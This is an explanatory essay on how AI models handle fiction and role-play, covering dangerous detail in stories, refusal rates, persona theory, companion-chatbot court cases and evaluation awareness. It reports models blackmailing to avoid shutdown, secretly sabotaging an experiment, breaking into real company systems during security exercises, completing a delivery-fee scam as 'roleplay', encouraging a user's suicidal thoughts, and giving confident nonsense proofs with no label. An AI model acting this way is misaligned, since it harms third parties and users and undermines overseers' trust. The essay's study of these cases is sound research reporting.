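In a 2013 study by Fazio and colleagues, people knew they were reading fiction but later came to believe the story's false claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. *Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) cites the study in a review of how people keep fact and fiction apart in memory. Its other examples include a reader who comes to believe from a novel that mental illness is contagious, and a viewer who concludes from a cartoon that violence causes no serious injury.

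Context, such as a cover titled "Fairy Tales", helps a reader recognise a story as fiction while she is reading it. When she later tries to remember a fact from the book, she usually no longer has the cover in front of her, and the memory itself may not help her much in telling whether the book was fiction. In a 2022 study, Gander and Gander found no difference in clarity or visual detail between memories of stories labelled as fact and memories of stories labelled as fiction.

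Gander and colleagues think people may separate fact from fiction by remembering where they learned something, by judging from its content whether it could be real, or through a memory's direct link to the idea of fiction. Judging by content works well for dragons but badly for a fictional doctor's claim that foul air causes scurvy, unless the reader already knows some medicine.

People usually keep fact and fiction apart, according to the review, so one wrong line in a whaling story probably won't mislead most readers. Role-play may carry more risk than a novel. Gander and colleagues point out that someone who took part in a live role-play can remember that the king's assassination was fictional but that she really hid in a forest. Similarly, a user who plays a feverish sailor only imagines the fever, but she really asks a medical question and reads an answer, which she may later remember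 as advice.

### Poison in the captain's coffee

Suppose a novelist asks for a chapter in which a ship's steward murders the captain with something from the medicine chest. An accurate method would also work on a real person. The model could refuse to write the chapter, keep the method vague, get it wrong on purpose, or write the scene without the procedure.

A refusal is honest and reveals no dangerous information, but it leaves the novelist without her chapter, and murder by poison is an ordinary subject for fiction. Refusing makes more sense when even a little accurate detail could help somebody kill thousands of people, as with biological weapons, or when the request contains so little story that the response would be only a procedure.

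Vagueness suits many stories. In a sea adventure, it may be enough that the steward put something in the coffee. A detective story needs more detail, because the reader can't work out who did it without knowing who had the key to the chest or how soon the captain fell ill.

A model can also be vague about one number and precise about everything around it. In a case from Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the model declined to give a dose for an injection but described in detail how to make the injection safer. Anthropic says it grades these tests strictly and that many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use. The example did not come from a story, but a model writing one could similarly leave out the amount of poison and describe every other step.

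Writing the method wrong on purpose is probably the worst choice, although it seems to protect everyone while keeping the scene vivid. The model would have to know the correct method and change it enough to make it harmless. A wrong dose can still kill, and a reader who knows some chemistry might correct a small error. The novelist may also believe the detail and repeat it in an interview. Developers' published rules allow a model to invent facts for a story, but a novelist who has asked for accuracy does not expect the model to falsify them.

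The model can avoid deceiving her by openly inventing a poison, such as a grey bark that the steward bought in port. Nobody can buy the bark or learn anything false about a real drug from it. An invented poison suits an adventure story better than a classic mystery. Ronald Knox's 1929 rules for detective fiction forbid undiscovered poisons because they give the reader no fair chance of solving the crime.

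In most cases, the model can write the whole scene and leave out only the procedure. In a poisoning mystery, for example, the doctor might find that a bottle is lighter than it was on Sunday. The captain might complain that his coffee is bitter, and the steward, who always finishes the pot, might pour it away. These details give a detective clues without revealing what to buy or how much to use. Some writers will still want to know the amount. The model can tell them, outside the story, that it left the amount out, so they don't mistake the scene for a complete account.

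Some texts can do harm without containing dangerous facts. Claude Opus 5 declined when testers asked it to write tweets in which fictional people reacted to a political debate. Anthropic reports that the model cited the risk of astroturfing, meaning that somebody could use the tweets as a template for faking public support. Someone could still post the tweets even though the people in them were fictional.

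### How much do refusals change under a fictional frame?

Anthropic's September 2026 card gives refusal rates for five models, measured on single requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The first two columns of figures show how often a model answered a harmful request without helping to cause the harm. The last two show how often it refused a harmless request on a sensitive subject. Anthropic tested the models through its API, the interface for software developers, without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). It also tested them with the system prompt from its chat site, claude.ai, where Mythos 5 is not available.

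| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests, API | Same, claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests, API | Same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not tested | 0.03% | not tested |

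These rates combine every kind of request, so they cannot show the effect of a fictional frame. The best evidence in the card comes from the policy experts who read the test conversations. They thought Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more easily swayed than Mythos 5 by framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when a user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic says it had noticed a similar susceptibility to fictional and role-play framings in Claude Opus 5. The experts did not find these patterns everywhere, and the claude.ai system prompt partly corrected them.

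The experts also found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a long conversation. A role-play can last for hundreds of messages, so tests of single requests probably underestimate the risk. System prompts seem to matter a great deal. Fable 5.1 helped with the harm in about 5.3% of tests without a system prompt and 0.5% with the claude.ai system prompt. A company that builds a role-play app on the API writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume its app will match the claude.ai figure.

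*VirtualCrime* (2026) reports a much larger effect of framing in a simulation of crimes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in 4.5% of runs when it was not told the crimes were real, and in 73.2% when it was told that a user was carrying out its plans in the real world and that it was responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 91.8% of runs even without being told this. The six models from other developers did not refuse under any framing.

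The refusals did not depend on whether a model rated the claim credible. Both Claude models almost never did, yet Sonnet refused far more often when given the claim. DeepSeek-R1 rated the strongest version credible in about 95% of runs and still never refused. The refusals seem to have come when the researchers questioned the models about logs of the simulated crimes, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would stop partway through planning one. The results still suggest that convincing a model that the harm is real may not be enough to make it refuse.

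### Stories that models refuse or soften

Refusal rates for harmless requests are low. Fable 5.1 refused about one in 300 on claude.ai and none on the API. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports late 2025 rates of 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. These are common subjects for thrillers, so thriller writers may get more refusals than average, but none of these figures separates fiction from other requests.

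A model can also write a villain when asked but make him less villainous than the writer wanted. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 characters from existing stories, divided equally among moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, good people with flaws, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Each model received a character's profile and a scene to continue. Other language models then marked where the reply did not fit the character and rated each fault from 1 to 5.

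The average score across all the models tested was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Each point of severity takes half a point off the score, so the gap between paragons and villains is equivalent to roughly one extra minor fault per character. Most of the drop is between flawed characters and egoists, which suggests that models have trouble even with characters who are selfish but not outright malicious. They did especially badly with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced subtle malice with open aggression. For example, a first mate who should be quietly turning the crew against the captain might shout threats at him instead.

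Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which is plausible, but their results do not show it directly. Scores fell most between flawed characters and egoists for qwen3-max (0.65) and grok-4 (0.56), compared with 0.45 for Claude Opus 4.1. Caution would explain this order only if qwen3-max and grok-4 were more cautious than Claude. The scoring models may also find manipulation harder to recognise than kindness.

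Refusal rates do not measure the problem of softened villains. A model could accept every request for a mutiny story and still write mutineers who apologise to the captain. Softening villains is also a poor way to make a model safer, because it can write a manipulative first mate without explaining how to make a poison.

### Learning to bully and playing a bully

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory that bears on whether a model that plays a cruel character well becomes more likely to be cruel after the story ends. To predict text well, a model has to learn how people and characters of many kinds behave. Marks, Lindsey and Olah call these characters *personas*. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users normally talk to. The model is like an author, and the Assistant is one of its characters.

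On this theory, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose a developer trains a model on wrong answers to medical questions. A well-meaning expert would be unlikely to give those answers, so the training makes it more likely that the Assistant is malicious or sarcastic, and the model then behaves harmfully in unrelated conversations too. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In a less sinister case, a model trained to use archaic bird names then said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 1880s, apparently because the training had suggested that the Assistant lived in that period.

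The context of a training example can change what a model learns from it. Marks and colleagues point out that praising a child for bullying teaches him to be a bully, but praising him for playing a bully in a school play teaches him to act. Similarly, in experiments, models that learned to write insecure code unasked became broadly misaligned, but models did not when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that a Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Asking for the cheating during training removed that desire.

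If a developer trains a model on conversations in which users ask it to play a ship's doctor in 1840 and the doctor blames scurvy on foul air, the theory predicts that the model will learn to play a mistaken doctor. It predicts that a model trained to give the same answers to plain questions about scurvy will instead learn that the Assistant misinforms patients.

Training a model to play villains can lower its safety scores. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) describes how researchers trained a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, on role-play dialogue. They labelled 21 of the 95 characters as villains and raised the villains' share of the dialogue in steps from none to half. As the share rose, the model became better at role-play, but its safety scores fell steadily. If playing a villain taught only acting, the scores should have stayed the same. Extra training alone can't account for the fall, because it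 grew with the villains' share. A fictional frame may reduce what a model learns about its own character from the roles it plays, but not eliminate it.

The theory also gives developers a reason not to train models to write hazardous details wrong on purpose. Marks and colleagues compare two ways of training a model to keep its instructions secret. They expect the Assistant to become more willing to lie if it is trained to say, falsely, that it does not know the instructions. Training it to say that it cannot reveal them avoids this. By the same reasoning, training a model to give trusting novelists a false dose may make it less honest elsewhere, but training it to say that it has left the dose out should not.

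Anthropic is confident that the theory captures an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less sure whether the theory is complete, or whether it will still hold as developers make the later stage of training longer and more intensive.

### How far is the doctor from the Assistant?

A model can also change its conduct within a single conversation, without further training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, with five different instructions for each role, and recorded its internal activity. They averaged the activity for each role, then averaged the results across all the roles. The *Assistant axis* is the direction from this overall average to the average activity during the model's normal behaviour. Roles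 such as consultant and reviewer are near the Assistant end of the axis, while ghost and bard are far from it.

Some personas raised the share of harmful questions that the models answered harmfully from between 0.5% and 4.5% to between 65.3% and 88.5%. But earlier researchers had designed these personas to make models comply with such requests. The figures therefore show what somebody determined to misuse the models could achieve, and may not apply to ordinary role-play, such as when a user asks the model to play a ship's doctor.

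In a second experiment, which is closer to ordinary fiction, Lu and colleagues gave a model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, then followed with a harmful question. Roles further from the Assistant tended to give more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The kind of character also matters, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though the two are about equally far from the Assistant. A model playing a conscientious doctor is probably safer than one playing a poisoner, even if both speak like people from 1840.

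Models also moved along the axis without being given a role. In 100 simulated conversations on each of several subjects, they stayed close to the Assistant when helping with writing or code. They moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems, pressed them about their own nature, or asked them to write in a particular voice. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Role-play with a lonely or distressed user combines an assumed voice with emotional talk, so it deserves more care than a story about an everyday subject.

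The model's position in each reply depended mostly on the latest message, which predicted 53% to 77% of the variation. If that holds for role-play, the model should quickly return to the Assistant persona when a user stops the story and asks a plain factual question. This fits the earlier finding that models playing Darwin and other historical figures on instructions alone barely changed how they represented the truth.

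Lu and colleagues also limited how far a model could move along the axis by raising its internal activity to a typical level whenever it fell below that level. This cut harmful answers to the persona-based requests by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of those tests involved playing a villain or a ghost. The limit might well make such characters duller, since it keeps the model close to the character of a helpful consultant.

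### What is a persona?

A model's limits may weaken whenever it plays another character if they belong only to the Assistant, and not to something that remains when other characters speak. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities for what underlies the characters. A model might have alien goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask, or it might run characters the way an operating system runs programs, without having goals of its own. It might also contain a simple mechanism that picks whichever persona suits its training.

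Another possibility is that an actor plays the Assistant, perhaps unfaithfully, like someone who uses the part of Hamlet to demand better pay. Marks and colleagues also suggest that a model might follow a story's usual course even though no character has chosen it. In *Breaking Bad*, for example, a mild chemistry teacher gradually becomes a drug lord. If the whaler story began to resemble that kind of plot, a model could turn the kindly doctor into a murderer because such plots usually develop that way.

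*Fictionalism about Personas* defends *fictionalism*, the view that even the Assistant is a fictional character whom the model writes. On this view, researchers should avoid treating a character's traits as traits of the model. The paper rejects two common accounts of what a persona is. *Realism* holds that a model playing a persona really has its beliefs and desires, but the paper objects that realism can't explain how training would produce them. *Simulationism* holds that the model simulates the persona, which, taken literally, raises difficult questions about what it is simulating.

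If fictionalism is right, a model may fill in the Assistant's unstated traits from genre, as readers do when they assume that the dragon Scrulch breathes fire. In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about keeping its goal secret, and the model then wrote that its goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think this goal came from familiar stories about dangerous AI, because nothing in the model's training would have rewarded making paperclips.

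In a debate quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, the philosopher David Chalmers instead argues that Claude "realizes" the Assistant, which he distinguishes from playing a role. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the paper on the persona selection model, asks whether a model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines realizes Kennedy too. If the model is only playing Kennedy, Lindsey sees little evidence that the Assistant is different.

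The essay partly agrees with Chalmers. A model that identified as Kennedy would soon encounter contradictions, since it can't telephone his wife and it knows programming languages he never heard of. A model that identifies as an AI assistant encounters users and software tools, which fit that identity. The essay therefore predicts that training that involves contact with the real world will favour the Assistant over Kennedy, but it does not test this. The same problem applies to the ship's doctor, who cannot really walk to the locker and count the lemons.

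Some of Claude's preferences seem to remain when the Assistant is not speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's unfinished message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. The model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. When given a non-conversational document that began to list instructions for making a biological weapon, the model always changed the subject.

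The high rates of harmful answers in *The Assistant Axis* came from different models and covered many kinds of harm, so they don't necessarily conflict with these results. The strictest limits may hold whichever character is speaking, while milder ones depend more on the character. A developer of a role-play app therefore has good reason to test the model both as the doctor and as the Assistant.

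## How can a model tell whether it is in a fiction at all?

The defaults described so far work only if the model and the user both know that they are telling a story. A fictional frame is a shared understanding, so there isn't one if only one of them is playing. For example, a model may start role-playing without telling a user who wants a real answer. A user may present her own symptoms as her character's. A model that can use software may mistake a real company for part of an exercise.

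A passage about bleeding gums can come from a novelist or a patient, and the model often has only the text to go on. That text may be incomplete. According to OpenAI's Model Spec, ChatGPT drops part of a conversation that has grown too long, and the user may not know this. If the missing part is the message where the user proposed a story about a whaler, the model has to work out from a page of dialogue about scurvy whether it is in a fiction.

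### The model plays and the user doesn't know

A user of Google's Gemini 3 asked it to extend a theorem about matrices to finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. The theorem depends on the size of numbers, and finite fields have no suitable notion of size. The model correctly replied that the theorem has no direct equivalent there. The user told it to come up with one anyway, inventing its own measure of size if necessary. The model's tone became more theatrical, and it announced a new theorem, which was nonsense. When the user pointed out an elementary mistake, the model produced a second nonsensical version, and later a third.

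The user then asked it to apply the third version to open problems in computer science. It produced a purported proof that P = BPP, which means that any problem a computer can solve quickly with random choices can also be solved quickly without them. It also produced a purported result that would imply P = NP, which means that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. When the user asked for a proof that P and BPP differ, it produced a purported proof of that too. None of its answers came with a disclaimer that it wasn't serious.

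The user had been provoking the model on purpose, and concluded that one sentence was enough to start it role-playing. Somebody who sincerely hoped for a new theorem could have written the same sentence and received the same confident replies. The user thought this resembled conversations that have reinforced people's delusions, and that models could easily help by making clear when they are role-playing. The user also doubted posted screenshots of models describing painful memories of their training, since an earlier message may have invited the model to role-play.

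One reader objected that the user had rejected a sensible answer and demanded something impossible, which amounts to asking for make-believe. That may explain why the model wrote nonsense, but not why it didn't label it. The model may also have been only giving in to an insistent user, rather than playing, without noticing its mistakes. Either way, it had already given the right answer and could have repeated it above the invented theorem.

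Models can also treat a task as role-play when nobody has mentioned a story. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) instructed ten models to act as an online seller who offers free furniture and collects a delivery fee in advance, which is a common scam. Other copies of the same models played the buyers, so nobody lost real money, but the instructions did not tell the sellers this. The buyer paid in advance in 61% of 1,200 conversations. In 133 of those, the seller took the money after recognising a possible scam. Some models treated the supposed fiction as permission, and DeepSeek's reasoning in one conversation included "This is roleplay. We comply."

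A model can think it is playing a seller without considering whether the buyer is real. Squire found that sellers who recognised the scam tended to judge their own honesty, and suggests that models instead ask what risks the other person faces. This question is useful because a model can often answer it without knowing whether it is in a fiction. A fictional sailor's death from scurvy doesn't harm the user, but a buyer who sends a stranger $70 may lose it, whatever role the seller thinks it is playing.

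### The user stops playing

Suppose a user has spent an hour playing a feverish sailor in a story set in 1840. She writes that his chest has felt tight since noon, that the pain is spreading to his left arm, and that he wonders whether to lie down. All of this fits the story, so she may be adding a plot twist, but she may also be describing her own heart attack.

The table lists some signs that a user may no longer be playing. They come from common sense, not from an experiment, and each has an innocent explanation.

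| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Her sailor mentions a bus, a phone or a modern medicine | A slip or a joke |
| She adds a symptom that the plot has no use for | She is preparing a later scene |
| She drops the sailor's way of speaking and writes short, hurried messages | She is tired or typing on a phone |
| She repeats a question that the doctor has already answered in character | She wants a better line |
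| She asks for a dose, an address or a time that she could act on | She wants the scene to be accurate |
| The sailor acquires her own age, job or troubles | Many writers base characters on themselves |
| She asks whether the doctor will miss her tomorrow | Affectionate play |

A model needs fewer signs that a story describes the user's real life when the consequences would be serious if it did. If a sailor in the story has chest pain, that alone is enough reason to check whether the user has it too. If the sailor has only been given the user's dull job, the model can wait for more signs before asking.

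OpenAI's general advice for an unclear change of subject is to assume that the earlier context still applies where that is plausible, while considering cues such as the time between messages. This is sensible when the question is how many lemons are on board. It is riskier if the user returns after two days and writes only "it's worse", because she may not mean the sailor's fever.

When a user writes about a sailor's medical emergency and might be describing her own, the model can ask her in its own voice whether this is happening to her, and tell her to call emergency services now if it is. Having a doctor in the story shout for help on deck would not tell her anything outside the story. If she replies that she is fine, the model can go back to the scene in the sailor's bunk.

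A warning may fail if the other side takes it for a trick. In Squire's experiment, Meta's Muse, playing the seller, sometimes interrupted its pitch to warn the buyer about the scam. The buyer, played by the same model, sometimes dismissed the warning as an injection, meaning text planted to hijack a model. In one conversation the seller then went back to its pitch, and the buyer paid. A human user is unlikely to make this mistake, but a model talking to her could. If told never to break character, it might treat her plain statement that she is ill as an attempt to derail the scene.

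### What courts have established about companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a friend or lover in a story with no set ending. It may also remember details of the user's life, which makes it harder to tell which exchanges are role-play.

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. That reply would be ordinary in a story about assassins, and Chail did borrow part of his identity from *Star Wars*, but he meant what he wrote. He pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, accepting that he had lost touch with reality and become psychotic. The conviction does not establish whether he would have gone to Windsor without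 the chatbot.

In the best-known American case, which did not reach trial, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. Her complaint alleges that he had become dependent on a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*, and that in their last exchange he spoke of coming home to the character and the chatbot urged him to. In a romance, those words could describe a reunion, but according to the complaint, he meant his death.

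In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would be legally sufficient, so the ruling did not determine what caused the boy's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

### Real companies in a pretend exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that mistook reality for fiction. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a practice machine and find hidden information. They were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside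 partner, the models did have access, and they treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. That was the correct year, but a model learns mostly from text written before its release, so the true date can look invented to it. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target had no connection with the exercise, but by then it had already broken in.

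Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and says it was arguably reasonable for the models to believe the systems were simulated. Designers of such exercises deliberately add realistic details, so a convincing company website is weak evidence that a system is real. But this defence does not apply to Opus 4.7 after it recognised that the system was real. Anthropic also criticises how far Mythos 5 went, regardless of what it believed. Only the newest model stopped, but Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

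### Does suspecting a test change what a model does?

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, but some of their cues were poor. Among real conversations, every judge found those with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, mainly because of the style of its replies.

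A model may represent a situation as a test without ever saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models separated test questions from ordinary chat, with a best score above 0.7 on the same measure. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions showed no sign of suspicion. Models were hardly more likely to mention a test when their internal activity most strongly indicated one. The test questions came from standard benchmarks, so the measurement may partly reflect their wording. Even so, researchers can't assume that a model believes a scenario is real just because it doesn't mention a test.

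A model can also be more or less suspicious. *Trilemma* (2026) distinguishes a model that thinks somebody built the situation to test it from one that only notices something artificial about how the software runs, such as a clock that advances whenever the model uses a tool. An odd clock is weak evidence that the people are invented, since real people also use software with odd clocks.

In 2025, researchers including some at Anthropic reported that models in experimental scenarios would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), placed models in a fictional research project at an AI company. The project was about to run an experiment that the models had reason to object to. In 20 runs with each model, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 that it might be in a test, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in five, and no model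 from another developer did so in more than two.

Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test (58%) and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't (50%). One more case of sabotage among those 8 would have made the second rate higher. The model that most often suspected a test also sabotaged in secret most often. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that it did both because it recognised the scenario as a test, but their results don't show this.

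The evidence from the furniture scam is just as unclear. Squire could read the seller's reasoning in 934 conversations, and in 90 of them it included suspicion that the situation was staged. Most of the 90 came from Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. Squire thinks this suspicion may have made the models look slightly safer. But Opus usually let the buyer keep the money, while Kimi took it in 93% of its conversations, more than any other model.

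Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested give better evidence of cause, but their results also conflict. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that models misbehaved more once researchers removed their awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other work in which the effect varied in size and direction between models, and a study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on their answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports only weak links between detecting a test and behaving differently in it. Suspecting a test may make some models behave better because they expect to be observed, and others worse because they expect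 no consequences.

### Which mistake costs more?

A model that is unsure whether a situation is real can make two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that it is real, *R* the cost of treating something real as fiction, and *F* the cost of treating fiction as real. Treating the situation as fiction then has an expected cost of *pR*, and treating it as real has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. It is better to treat it as real when

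*p > F / (F + R)*

Suppose that ignoring a real heart attack is 10,000 times as bad as interrupting a scene. The model should then check on the user if the chance that she is ill is more than about 1 in 10,000. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be one half, and the chance that a user who had just proposed a whaling story was ill would normally be far below that. The harms of interrupting and of staying in the scene are closer to equal when the ship's doctor blames foul air for a sailor's scurvy.

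The sizes of these harms are guesses, and *F* depends on what the model does when it treats a story as real. A one-line question barely interrupts a novelist, while a refusal leaves her without her chapter. If a model reported a fictional mutiny to the police, it could harm an innocent user. A small chance that something is real therefore justifies a question or a pause, but not drastic action. Repeated questions also become tiresome. Someone writing a hospital drama will mention chest pain many times, so once she has said she is well, the model should wait for a new sign that she may be ill before asking again.

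In conversation, the best default is for the model to keep to the story the user has set up, check with the user if there is a serious sign that they have left it, and never start role-playing without saying so. The model has to judge whether it is in a fiction, because the doctor's false theory is acceptable only if the user knows it belongs to a story.

Whether a model thinks it is in a fiction matters much less when it acts with tools, because an email sent from a real account reaches its recipient either way. In its constitution, as quoted by Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed." OpenAI asks for extra care with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The safest default is to treat every such action as real.

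OpenAI makes an exception when somebody explicitly tells the model that its actions have no real consequences. But Anthropic had told its models this in a prompt, and the statement was false. The more harm an action could do, the less a model should rely on such a statement alone. It can edit a file because the prompt calls it a practice file, but before breaking into a computer, it should have a list of the machines in the exercise. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope. A model that reaches a machine not on the list should stop and ask. If the machine is simulated, the researchers lose some time and may underestimate what the model can do, but if it is real, stopping prevents an attack on somebody who never agreed to take part.
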